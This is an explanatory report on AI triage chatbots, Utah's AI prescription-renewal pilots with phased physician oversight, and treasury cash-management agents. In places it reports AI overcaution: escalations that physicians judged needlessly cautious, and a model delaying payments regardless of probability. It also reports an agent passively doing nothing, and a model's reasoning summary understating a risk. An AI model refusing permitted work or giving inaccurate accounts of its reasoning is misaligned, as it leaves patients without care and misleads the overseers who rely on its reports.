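Many people ask chatbots how urgent their symptoms are, with no clinician involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for this kind of question in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

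The chatbot under-triaged 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies (51.6%) and over-triaged 83 of 128 about clearly non-urgent conditions. The under-triage figure, which attracted a lot of attention, rests on only four written cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot under-triaged none of 128 responses. It seems to have recognised the classic emergencies and struggled with conditions that become dangerous as they develop.

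In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends also raised the share of responses with a changed triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed answers were still acceptable. The chatbot's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, appeared inconsistently. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and in none when the case also included normal test results.

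Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses when they had to answer with a letter in the original format, 50% when the patients' messages sounded natural and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the messages sounded natural but the models had to answer with a letter.

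All of the under-triaged free-text answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further sign was present. In a real conversation, the patient could have checked for that sign and replied. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

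Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that a clinic should test an agent the way it will be used. The clinic should test the category if the agent's answer goes into a queue as one, and allow follow-up questions in the test if a patient reads the answer. Their study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that the 51.6% was wrong for that product.

Later models also under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, though each figure comes from only 50 responses. *Large language models for late-life depression* found overall under-triage rates of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Even ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response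 only 12 times out of 30.

A single accuracy figure can hide these errors. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its written cases needed immediate emergency care. On these cases, a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would be right half the time and never miss an emergency, even though it would be useless in an ordinary clinic.

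### Triage tools in routine use

Evidence from real clinics is much thinner. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for prospective studies of triage tools with real primary care patients, published between January 2015 and November 2025, and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning or a language model.

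| Country and tool | Patients with a checked result | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Omaolo symptom checker | 877 | 17.2% | 29% |
| Netherlands, "Should I see a doctor?" app | 126 | 11% | 8% |
| Canada, prototype symptom checker | 581, including 281 in emergency departments | 2% | 27% of emergency department patients |

The fourth study compared the advice of an American Covid-19 tool with later hospital visits. Of 16 patients who went to an emergency department within 48 hours, the tool had failed to flag two.

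The rates in the table aren't comparable because each study defined under-triage differently. The Canadian study counted only missed urgent cases that might have led to harm. The Finnish researchers classed 97.6% of results as safe even though 17.2% were less urgent than a nurse's assessment, because they considered most of those differences harmless. They also reviewed 21 critical cases individually and found that none had put a patient at risk. None of the four studies followed patients over time to measure harm directly.

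Clinics and health services are already using AI triage without waiting for better evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues note that Rwanda's national service delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. Some companies have clinicians supervise the conversations more closely. Alan, a French health company, runs a chatbot called Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This is less demanding than AMIE's live supervision, but it still requires a doctor on duty.

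### Approve but not deny

Health insurers use a similar approve-but-not-deny rule for prior authorisation, which many treatments need and which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. Software may approve a request on its own, but a qualified person must decide any refusal. Refusals get this extra check because a wrong one may leave a patient untreated, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

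California adopted such a rule in Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. An insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. The ban on modifying care matters because approving 10 of 20 requested physiotherapy sessions is a partial refusal. The ban on delay stops an insurer from approving the easy requests immediately and leaving the rest unanswered.

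Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing a related arrangement, the WISeR model, in January 2026. In six states, technology companies review requests for certain services, including some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes but not emergency services. The companies may use AI, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on care it doesn't pay for, so they profit from the refusals that the clinician requirement is meant to restrain.

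A signature gives little protection if the clinician doesn't read the file. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had flagged the requests because the diagnosis did not match the treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report. The bills were for care that patients had already received, and the program was far simpler than a language model. But a rule that lets software approve requests and not deny them would have allowed the same basic design, because a doctor signed every refusal.

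Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors leave 40 patients wrongly refused, and reviewers who catch 5% leave 95. The rule also makes the reviewers' task harder because the software has already approved the easy requests. Reviewers see only the requests it recommends refusing, and automation bias makes them likely to agree.

California's law requires the decision to take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it lets regulators inspect the tools. A doctor who signs refusals without reading them would arguably break it. But to show this, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spend on a file and how often they overrule the software, as it would for loan officers who follow a credit score.

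### What US and EU law require

Under US law, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's device rules don't apply to it. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

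A triage agent that advises patients falls outside the exemption, because patients aren't health professionals. A note for a physician might qualify if it shows which of the patient's answers support each suggestion, and including a transcript beside the note helps with this. Notes for urgent cases are less likely to qualify, because the FDA has reasoned that a clinician making a time-critical decision may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

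The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, alongside systems that rank emergency calls. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The Act exempts systems that only prepare work for a person, unless they profile individuals. Profiling includes the automated assessment of someone's health, so a triage agent probably couldn't use the exemption even if a nurse confirmed every result. The EU has postponed the providers' duties to December 2027.

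A tool that only books routine appointments may not count as emergency triage. It could still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The duties for those products start in August 2028.

### When waiting is the larger danger

All of these rules assume that a clinician's review is worth the wait, which depends on the action the agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes telling patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance, and 60% of them turn out not to need one. A review that stops 90% of the unneeded calls saves 0.54 units per patient, where one unit is again the cost of an unneeded referral. If the review takes 20 minutes, and that delay adds 5% to the 50-unit cost for the 40% who have a real emergency, waiting adds one unit per patient. That is more than the review saves, so the agent should give the advice immediately and alert a clinician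 at the same time.

Suppose the agent proposes telling patients they can stay at home, and this is wrong for 1% of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of those errors saves 0.3 units per patient. A two-hour wait for that reassurance does very little harm to someone with a cold, so the review is worthwhile.

Patients can wait much longer than two hours for a review if cases pile up. If 80 patients use an agent overnight and a physician starts at eight in the morning and spends eight minutes on each case, the last patient gets an answer at 6:40 in the evening. The physician should read the most urgent cases first, but the agent's ranking then determines who waits all day. Each case therefore needs a deadline. If nobody has reviewed the case by then, the software should pass it to another clinician or raise its urgency, but should never close it.

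When no clinician is available, such as in a remote area on a Friday night, a patient may have to choose between an agent's advice and no advice until Monday. An agent that misses 10% of emergencies could still help if it sends the other 90% to hospital sooner than they would have gone. It could also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone. A health service can find out which effect is larger by asking patients what they had planned to do before using the agent and recording what they did afterwards. Until then, the service could let the agent send people to hospital but not let it tell them that waiting is safe.

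Raising a case's urgency doesn't help every waiting patient. Someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets needs a prescription, and an emergency department would be a slow and expensive way to get one. To remove the delay, the agent would need authority to finalise a decision. Utah is testing that authority for prescription renewals.

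## Widening authority in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once the software had completed a period of supervision. Doctronic runs a website where patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot and can pay to see a doctor by video. Its contract with the state is public and is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, although both sides have signed it.

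Utah law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. The state's AI policy office can temporarily relax such a rule, if the responsible regulator agrees, to learn whether to change it. The licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract.

### What the contract permits

The grant has much the same parts as the factory's spending limit:

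| Part of the limit | Doctronic's contract |
|---|---|
| Action | Renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written, without changing the treatment |
| Amount | 30, 60 or 90 days' supply |
| Category | 192 listed drugs and combinations, with controlled substances excluded |
| Patients | Utah residents whose identity and prescription Doctronic has verified |
| Number of uses | A limited number of renewals per drug before the patient must see a clinician |
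| Expiry | 12 months |

A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a US network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
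4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing problems.
6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

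Fixed rules can enforce the drug list and the length of supply. The fourth step relies on what the patient remembers and chooses to reveal, and Surescripts' record of the drugs pharmacies dispensed can correct only some of that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that may be missing, including laboratory results, a new kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a note that a hospital has stopped the drug. A renewal could therefore pass every check even if a hospital had stopped the drug a week earlier.

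The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record or a free video visit. It recommended that Doctronic only encourage these and record why patients decline, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also reasoned that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

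For some drugs, the office proposed narrower authority. Before renewing any of three anti-clotting drugs, the AI would ask the patient about bleeding and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache tablets. The page's account of changes to the contract does not mention the conditions for anti-clotting drugs.

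Every renewal carries a physician's name, even if no physician has read it. Under the contract, the licensing division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal was as its named prescriber, although the office says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

### Three phases and two ways of counting

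Schedule B of the contract sets out how the AI's authority widens:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the AI prepares prescriptions for release. In phases two and three, it executes within limits. The move to phase two is the bigger step because, although physicians still read every case, they do so after the prescription is issued, when a patient may have taken the drug before anyone finds a mistake. The contract sets no deadline for these reviews, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes them as taking place soon after the prescription is issued.

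Two press reports differ from the signed contract on physician review. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described review of the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the contract counts the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample in phase two, when the contract requires review of every renewal.

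The state has since changed the first count so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, phase one will require at least 2,250 prescriptions in total. The clotting class has only five drugs, so it may well stay under full review longest, which would be appropriate given its risks.

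However, a count of prescriptions can include several for the same patient. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription. Ten renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than ten renewals for ten patients, because the same gap in that patient's record could affect all ten renewals.

Schedule B also lists measures for judging each phase. Phase one uses the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, patient satisfaction and the time taken. The schedule sets no pass mark for any of these measures, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a tool must ordinarily reach a numeric rate of agreement before it advances. Measuring the approval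 rate could reward the wrong behaviour, since a company can raise it by escalating fewer cases.

The original evidence for Doctronic's competence, cited in its proposal, was a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal may depend on how a long illness has changed since the last visit.

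### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. These are the results for every 100 requests, worked out from the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*:

| AI's recommendation | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
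| Escalate | Found the AI too cautious | 9 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 9% were not necessarily errors, because the physician may have wanted a laboratory result that would have supported the renewal. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

The state also reported a higher figure, 97%, by counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary, which raised the share from 91%. Under dual approval, with both physicians required to approve, the share could not have exceeded 91%, and it might have been lower if the second physician had also reviewed the cases the first approved. If each physician independently questioned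 9% of renewals, both would approve only about 83%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed a recent hospital stay, the physician might not have known about it either. The state's office has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if its reviewers could see the patients' full records.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce calls the sample small. If physicians agreed with 91 out of 100 recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. If they agreed with 910 out of 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

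Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. The state's office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. If Doctronic tunes the system, its earlier results will come from a version patients no longer use. Any change that affects which cases the AI escalates should therefore restart at least part of the count towards promotion.

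The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an earlier status report covering about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

An outside security team also found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops blocked access to controlled substances. But a clean record among typical users is little evidence of how the system would handle someone seeking a drug they shouldn't have, so each new version needs its own security test.

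### What a clean record can show

Suppose a supervisor reviews *n* renewals and finds no serious error. If each renewal has a probability *p* of such an error, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

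*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

If the AI made a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, it would have a 78% chance of making none in 250. Doctronic could then pass phase one without a serious error and go on to make about 100 in its next 100,000 renewals. The 1,250 cases in phases one and two together would provide a much better test, but physicians can review the last 1,000 only after the AI has started acting alone.

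The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 250 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. The count should cover bad recommendations rather than injured patients, because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. An absence of injuries may therefore reflect the physicians' skill rather than the AI's.

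This is why it makes sense to promote each medication group separately. If only 20 of the first 250 prescriptions were for clotting drugs, and all 20 were free of errors, an error rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible for that group. Even 250 cases per group may include very few prescriptions for a particular drug, so the office would be wise to keep the riskiest drugs under full review longer than the rest of their group.

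### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who renew without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

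The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The physician review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases, when the AI will act before a physician reviews the renewal. In its reply, the department didn't say what results would justify moving to those phases.

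The state makes a better argument in its May memorandum, where it compares the AI with how renewals work in practice. In many clinics, a covering doctor approves a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Some patients also come to harm because they stop taking a drug that is too much trouble to renew. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and that an emergency doctor with little history can at least examine the patient. To settle the argument, the state would need to compare errors and missed doses among similar patients who renew through Doctronic and through ordinary clinics.

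In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The board and the state's office have since formed a joint working group.

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, analysed the contract in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries, and warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Examples would include changing the escalation threshold or adding the injectable diabetes drugs that Pavelle hopes to include later.

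Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the question of liability, mostly because nobody has brought it to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

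### The newer pilots

Utah has authorised two more renewal pilots. Legion Health's covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as a narrowly tailored agreement with its own phased human review. August AI's pilot, like the other two, starts with a physician reviewing every renewal. Its AI may send renewals directly to a pharmacist only after meeting the benchmarks in its agreement.

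On 5 October 2026, Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported a wider set of pilots, including acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, and its AI has authority that Doctronic's lacks, because it can diagnose a condition and start a treatment. Its limits are tighter in most other respects:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
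|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe for it |
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | A few low-risk creams and gels |
| Review before release | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Requirement for phase two | 250 prescriptions in a medication group and the office's approval, with no published pass mark | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops, across hundreds of cases |
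| Later sampling | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| After a severe adverse event | No automatic return to phase one | Immediate return to full physician review |

Nolla's hard stops are conditions under which the AI must not continue on its own, such as pregnancy, severe acne or a patient under 18. Requiring the AI to catch all of them is useful because an agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight. An AI could disagree with physicians in 15 of 300 cases and still meet the 95% bar, whether the disagreements were about the strength of a cream or a drug that might harm a pregnancy.

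Whether a pilot meets the bar also depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's early results would miss a 95% bar if only the first physician's judgement counted, but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not specify how to count cases where Nolla's two physicians disagree. It would be safer to count a case as agreement only if both physicians approve.

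Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, and its 12-month term ran out around 24 October. Its contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's public guidance allows up to two extensions. Under that guidance, renewal isn't automatic. As of 24 October, the guidance listed no renewal for Doctronic and no promotion to phase two for any pilot. If the office doesn't extend the agreement, the ordinary licensing rules will apply to Doctronic again.

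### Taking authority away again

By phase three, the state would depend on samples to notice that an AI had got worse. If an AI makes five bad renewals in a month, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad renewals they read, the chance of finding one in a 10% sample falls to 27%. At that rate of errors, the supervisor would need about six months of 10% samples for a 95% chance of including at least one, and patients would have received 30 bad renewals by then.

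Doctronic could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of certain drugs. Suppose it makes 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for clotting drugs, and its physicians review 100. If they review all 50 clotting-drug renewals and a random 50 of the rest, they will see every bad renewal of a clotting drug but will be less likely to find problems elsewhere. If all five bad renewals are among the other 950, the physicians have only about a 24% chance of reviewing at least one of them.

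Reviewers can also miss harm that appears later. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who has a stroke may never tell the company. Calling a sample of patients a month after renewal would reveal some of these cases, and checking hospital records would reveal more.

The contract lets the state end Doctronic's authority at any time and for any reason, but no event automatically returns the AI to phase one. Officials would have to decide under pressure whether to pull it back, while the company argued that one case proved little. Nolla's rule avoids that delay by requiring the company to report a severe event within 24 hours and physicians to go back to reviewing every prescription during the investigation.

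Smaller errors need a numerical trigger. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 3% of renewals and review 100 a month. A rule that returns the AI to phase one after eight or more disagreements in a month would be triggered by mistake in about 1% of months. If the true disagreement rate rose to 10%, the rule would be triggered in about 79% of months. A lower threshold would detect a decline sooner but would needlessly send more patients back to waiting for a physician.

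The AI should also lose some authority if its model changes, its escalation threshold is lowered or it loses access to Surescripts, even if nobody has found an error, because the evidence that justified that authority no longer applies. The state could limit the disruption by returning only the affected medication groups to phase one.

Returning to phase one requires enough physicians to review renewals. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and each review took three minutes, its physicians would need 500 hours a month. A company that had let its reviewers go would have to stop renewing prescriptions, and some patients would run out of medication. The state could require each company to keep reviewers on call. Utah's pharmacists could cover some of the gap, since they may already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's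 authorisation.

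## Treasury agents that recommend but do not pay

A company's treasury department keeps enough money in the right accounts and currencies to pay what the company owes. Its staff also arrange loans, invest spare cash and protect the company against changes in exchange rates. If the company sends money to the wrong account, there is often no time to correct the mistake before it does harm.

### One day's work

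Suppose the factory's parent company has $14 million in 30 accounts at four banks, and its three treasury staff use an agent. Its day might go as follows:

1. At seven in the morning, the agent collects the overnight balances.
2. It forecasts two weeks of receipts and payments for each account, and finds that the payroll account will be $800,000 short on Friday.
3. It proposes moving $1 million to the payroll account from the company's main account.
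4. It finds that the company will owe a German machine maker $2 million worth of euros in 90 days, and proposes a hedge. This is a contract that fixes now the rate at which the company will buy the euros later.
5. It assembles a file of 60 supplier payments, $1.2 million in total, for release that afternoon.

| Step | Largest likely loss | Can the company reverse it? | Suitable rung |
|---|---|---|---|
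| Collect balances | None directly, but a missing balance distorts every later step | Yes, by collecting them again | Read |
| Forecast | Interest on an unneeded loan, or a missed payroll | Yes, until someone acts on it | Recommend |
| Transfer between own accounts | About $140 in interest for each day the money is in the wrong account, or a missed payment from the account it left | Yes, usually the same day | Execute within limits |
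| Currency hedge | About $160,000 in an ordinary quarter if the hedge is in the wrong direction, and more in a crisis | Only by making the opposite trade at the market price | Prepare for release |
| Supplier payments | The whole $1.2 million | Only if the recipients or their banks cooperate | Prepare for release |

The transfer and the supplier payments are of similar size, but only the supplier payments leave the company. Errors in the first two steps carry forward into later ones. If one bank's balance fails to load and the agent treats it as zero, the forecast will show a shortage and the agent may propose borrowing money the company already has. The agent can collect balances without asking anyone, but it should stop and alert a person when one is missing or out of date.

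### The BIS simulation

The best-known test of a language model as a cash manager comes from *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Bank of Canada. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, written scenarios and asked what it would do. The model only advised, and no money moved.

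The scenarios concern a bank in a real-time gross settlement system, where large payments settle individually and are final immediately. To pay, the bank needs money at the central bank, which it gets by pledging collateral. It can also reuse money that other banks pay it during the day. Holding more money costs more, but holding less may delay payments. A company's treasury faces a similar choice, although it doesn't normally take part in such a system.

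| Situation | Model's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| How much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, with payments of $5 and probably $10 to make, and a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

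Aldasoro and Desai then varied the first scenario. The model gave the same answer in every run when they replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", and when they scaled the amounts up to billions of dollars. It also delayed the small payments in all ten runs at every probability of the urgent payment from 50% down to 0.5%. At 0.25% it did so in nine runs, and at 0.1% in seven.

They interpret this as a clear precautionary motive. But giving the same answer each time is a good sign only if the right answer doesn't change. When the urgent payment has a 0.5% chance of arising, delaying the small ones makes sense only if delaying the urgent one would cost more than 200 times as much. The prompt didn't include these costs. The model was cautious, but it may have ignored the probability.

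The second answer is weaker, as Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge. Sending the $1 payment leaves the bank with $9, and sending the $2 payment instead would leave $8. In either case, the bank can make an urgent $10 payment on time only if the expected incoming $2 arrives. The model therefore settled half as much as it could have at the same risk. It also gave the same answer when the chance of receiving the $2 was only 10%, although even sending $1 would then probably leave the bank unable to make the urgent payment on time.

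In the third scenario the model made a sensible recommendation but miscalculated the risk. The published summary of its reasoning puts the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, assuming that both incoming payments would have to fail. But the bank falls short if the $10 payment arises and either incoming payment fails. The chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is 40 times higher. Setting aside $5 is still cheaper on average than setting aside nothing or $10, unless the later borrowing is extremely expensive. However, a treasurer who approved the recommendation because the explanation looked careful would have accepted a badly understated risk.

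Ten runs are also few. Even ten identical answers are consistent with a model that answers differently up to about 26% of the time.

Aldasoro and Desai report that GPT-5 gave consistent results in the main scenarios. They also had ChatGPT's agent mode answer multiple-choice questions on cash management in an online form. Some questions described several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million, with options to process, defer, verify or flag them. The agent tended to call for a person to step in. Including "flag" as an option weakens this evidence because it hints that something may be wrong.

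The study has no human comparison group. Aldasoro and Desai note that they tested one agent at a time, without the rules of any particular payment system, so they could not observe how several banks' agents would affect one another. They expect models to do worse in events unlike their training data, and warn that similar agents could all react in the same way. They recommend starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and having people carry out or override each proposal.

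The 2025 working paper's abstract describes the agent as closely replicating prudent practice, while the later journal version more cautiously calls its recommendations "broadly consistent" with such practice. The International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) cites the BIS work for the claim that agents can manage liquidity independently, but the BIS work did not test that claim.

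### Newer models over a longer period

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder task. Each ran the finances of a simulated consumer lender for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent could close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. Money it raised arrived one to six months later. The simulation ended early if cash fell below zero.

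Only 16% of the runs lasted the full 11 years. GPT-5.4 ran out of cash every time, after 43 months on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro survived in half of its runs. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, did best, surviving in 80% of its runs, while a much larger model from the same family survived in 20%. Two experienced finance professionals also lasted the full 11 years. They closed the books in about 94% of months and built up cash early, before a downturn that ended most of the agents' runs between months 40 and 60.

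GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. It examined the company at the start, relied on that analysis as it went out of date, and eventually stopped engaging. This inaction may partly reflect the software around the model, since Han and colleagues used a single agent design. They ran most models only five times, and developers have since released stronger ones. The agents also acted on their own and mostly had to decide when to raise capital, so the study does not repeat the BIS test.

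Passivity is a serious problem for an agent that only recommends, because the person approving its proposals can reject a bad one but won't see one it failed to make. If the parent company's agent doesn't notice the payroll shortage, the treasurer's queue shows no sign of a problem. The company therefore needs a fixed rule, outside the model, that alerts someone whenever an account's expected balance falls below its minimum.

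Evidence from agents that handle real money also favours fixed rules, though it comes from trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents over six months. Their behaviour depended more on the surrounding software than on the models' reasoning. A rule that closed each position at preset prices did better than every policy that left the exit to the agent.

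### How a bank and a software company divide the work

J.P. Morgan, which sells payment services to company treasuries, published the white paper *Proof of Movement* in June 2026. The manufacturer in it is unnamed and the scenario appears to be illustrative, although Treasury Today's *A glimpse into agentic treasury future* (2026) calls the paper a case study.

Overnight, a manufacturer's treasury agent finds that a supplier has changed the currency of its invoices, which would leave $2.3 million exposed to exchange-rate changes over the quarter. The agent proposes a 90-day hedge, gets three quotes and queues the trade, which the treasurer approves in nine seconds. The agent also flags an invoice that may be a forgery and asks for approval to hold the payment. The chief financial officer sees that the company breaks a loan condition in 12% of 4,000 simulations. The software recommends borrowing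 from a credit line, but the officer thinks the software's assumptions are out of date and refers the matter to a committee.

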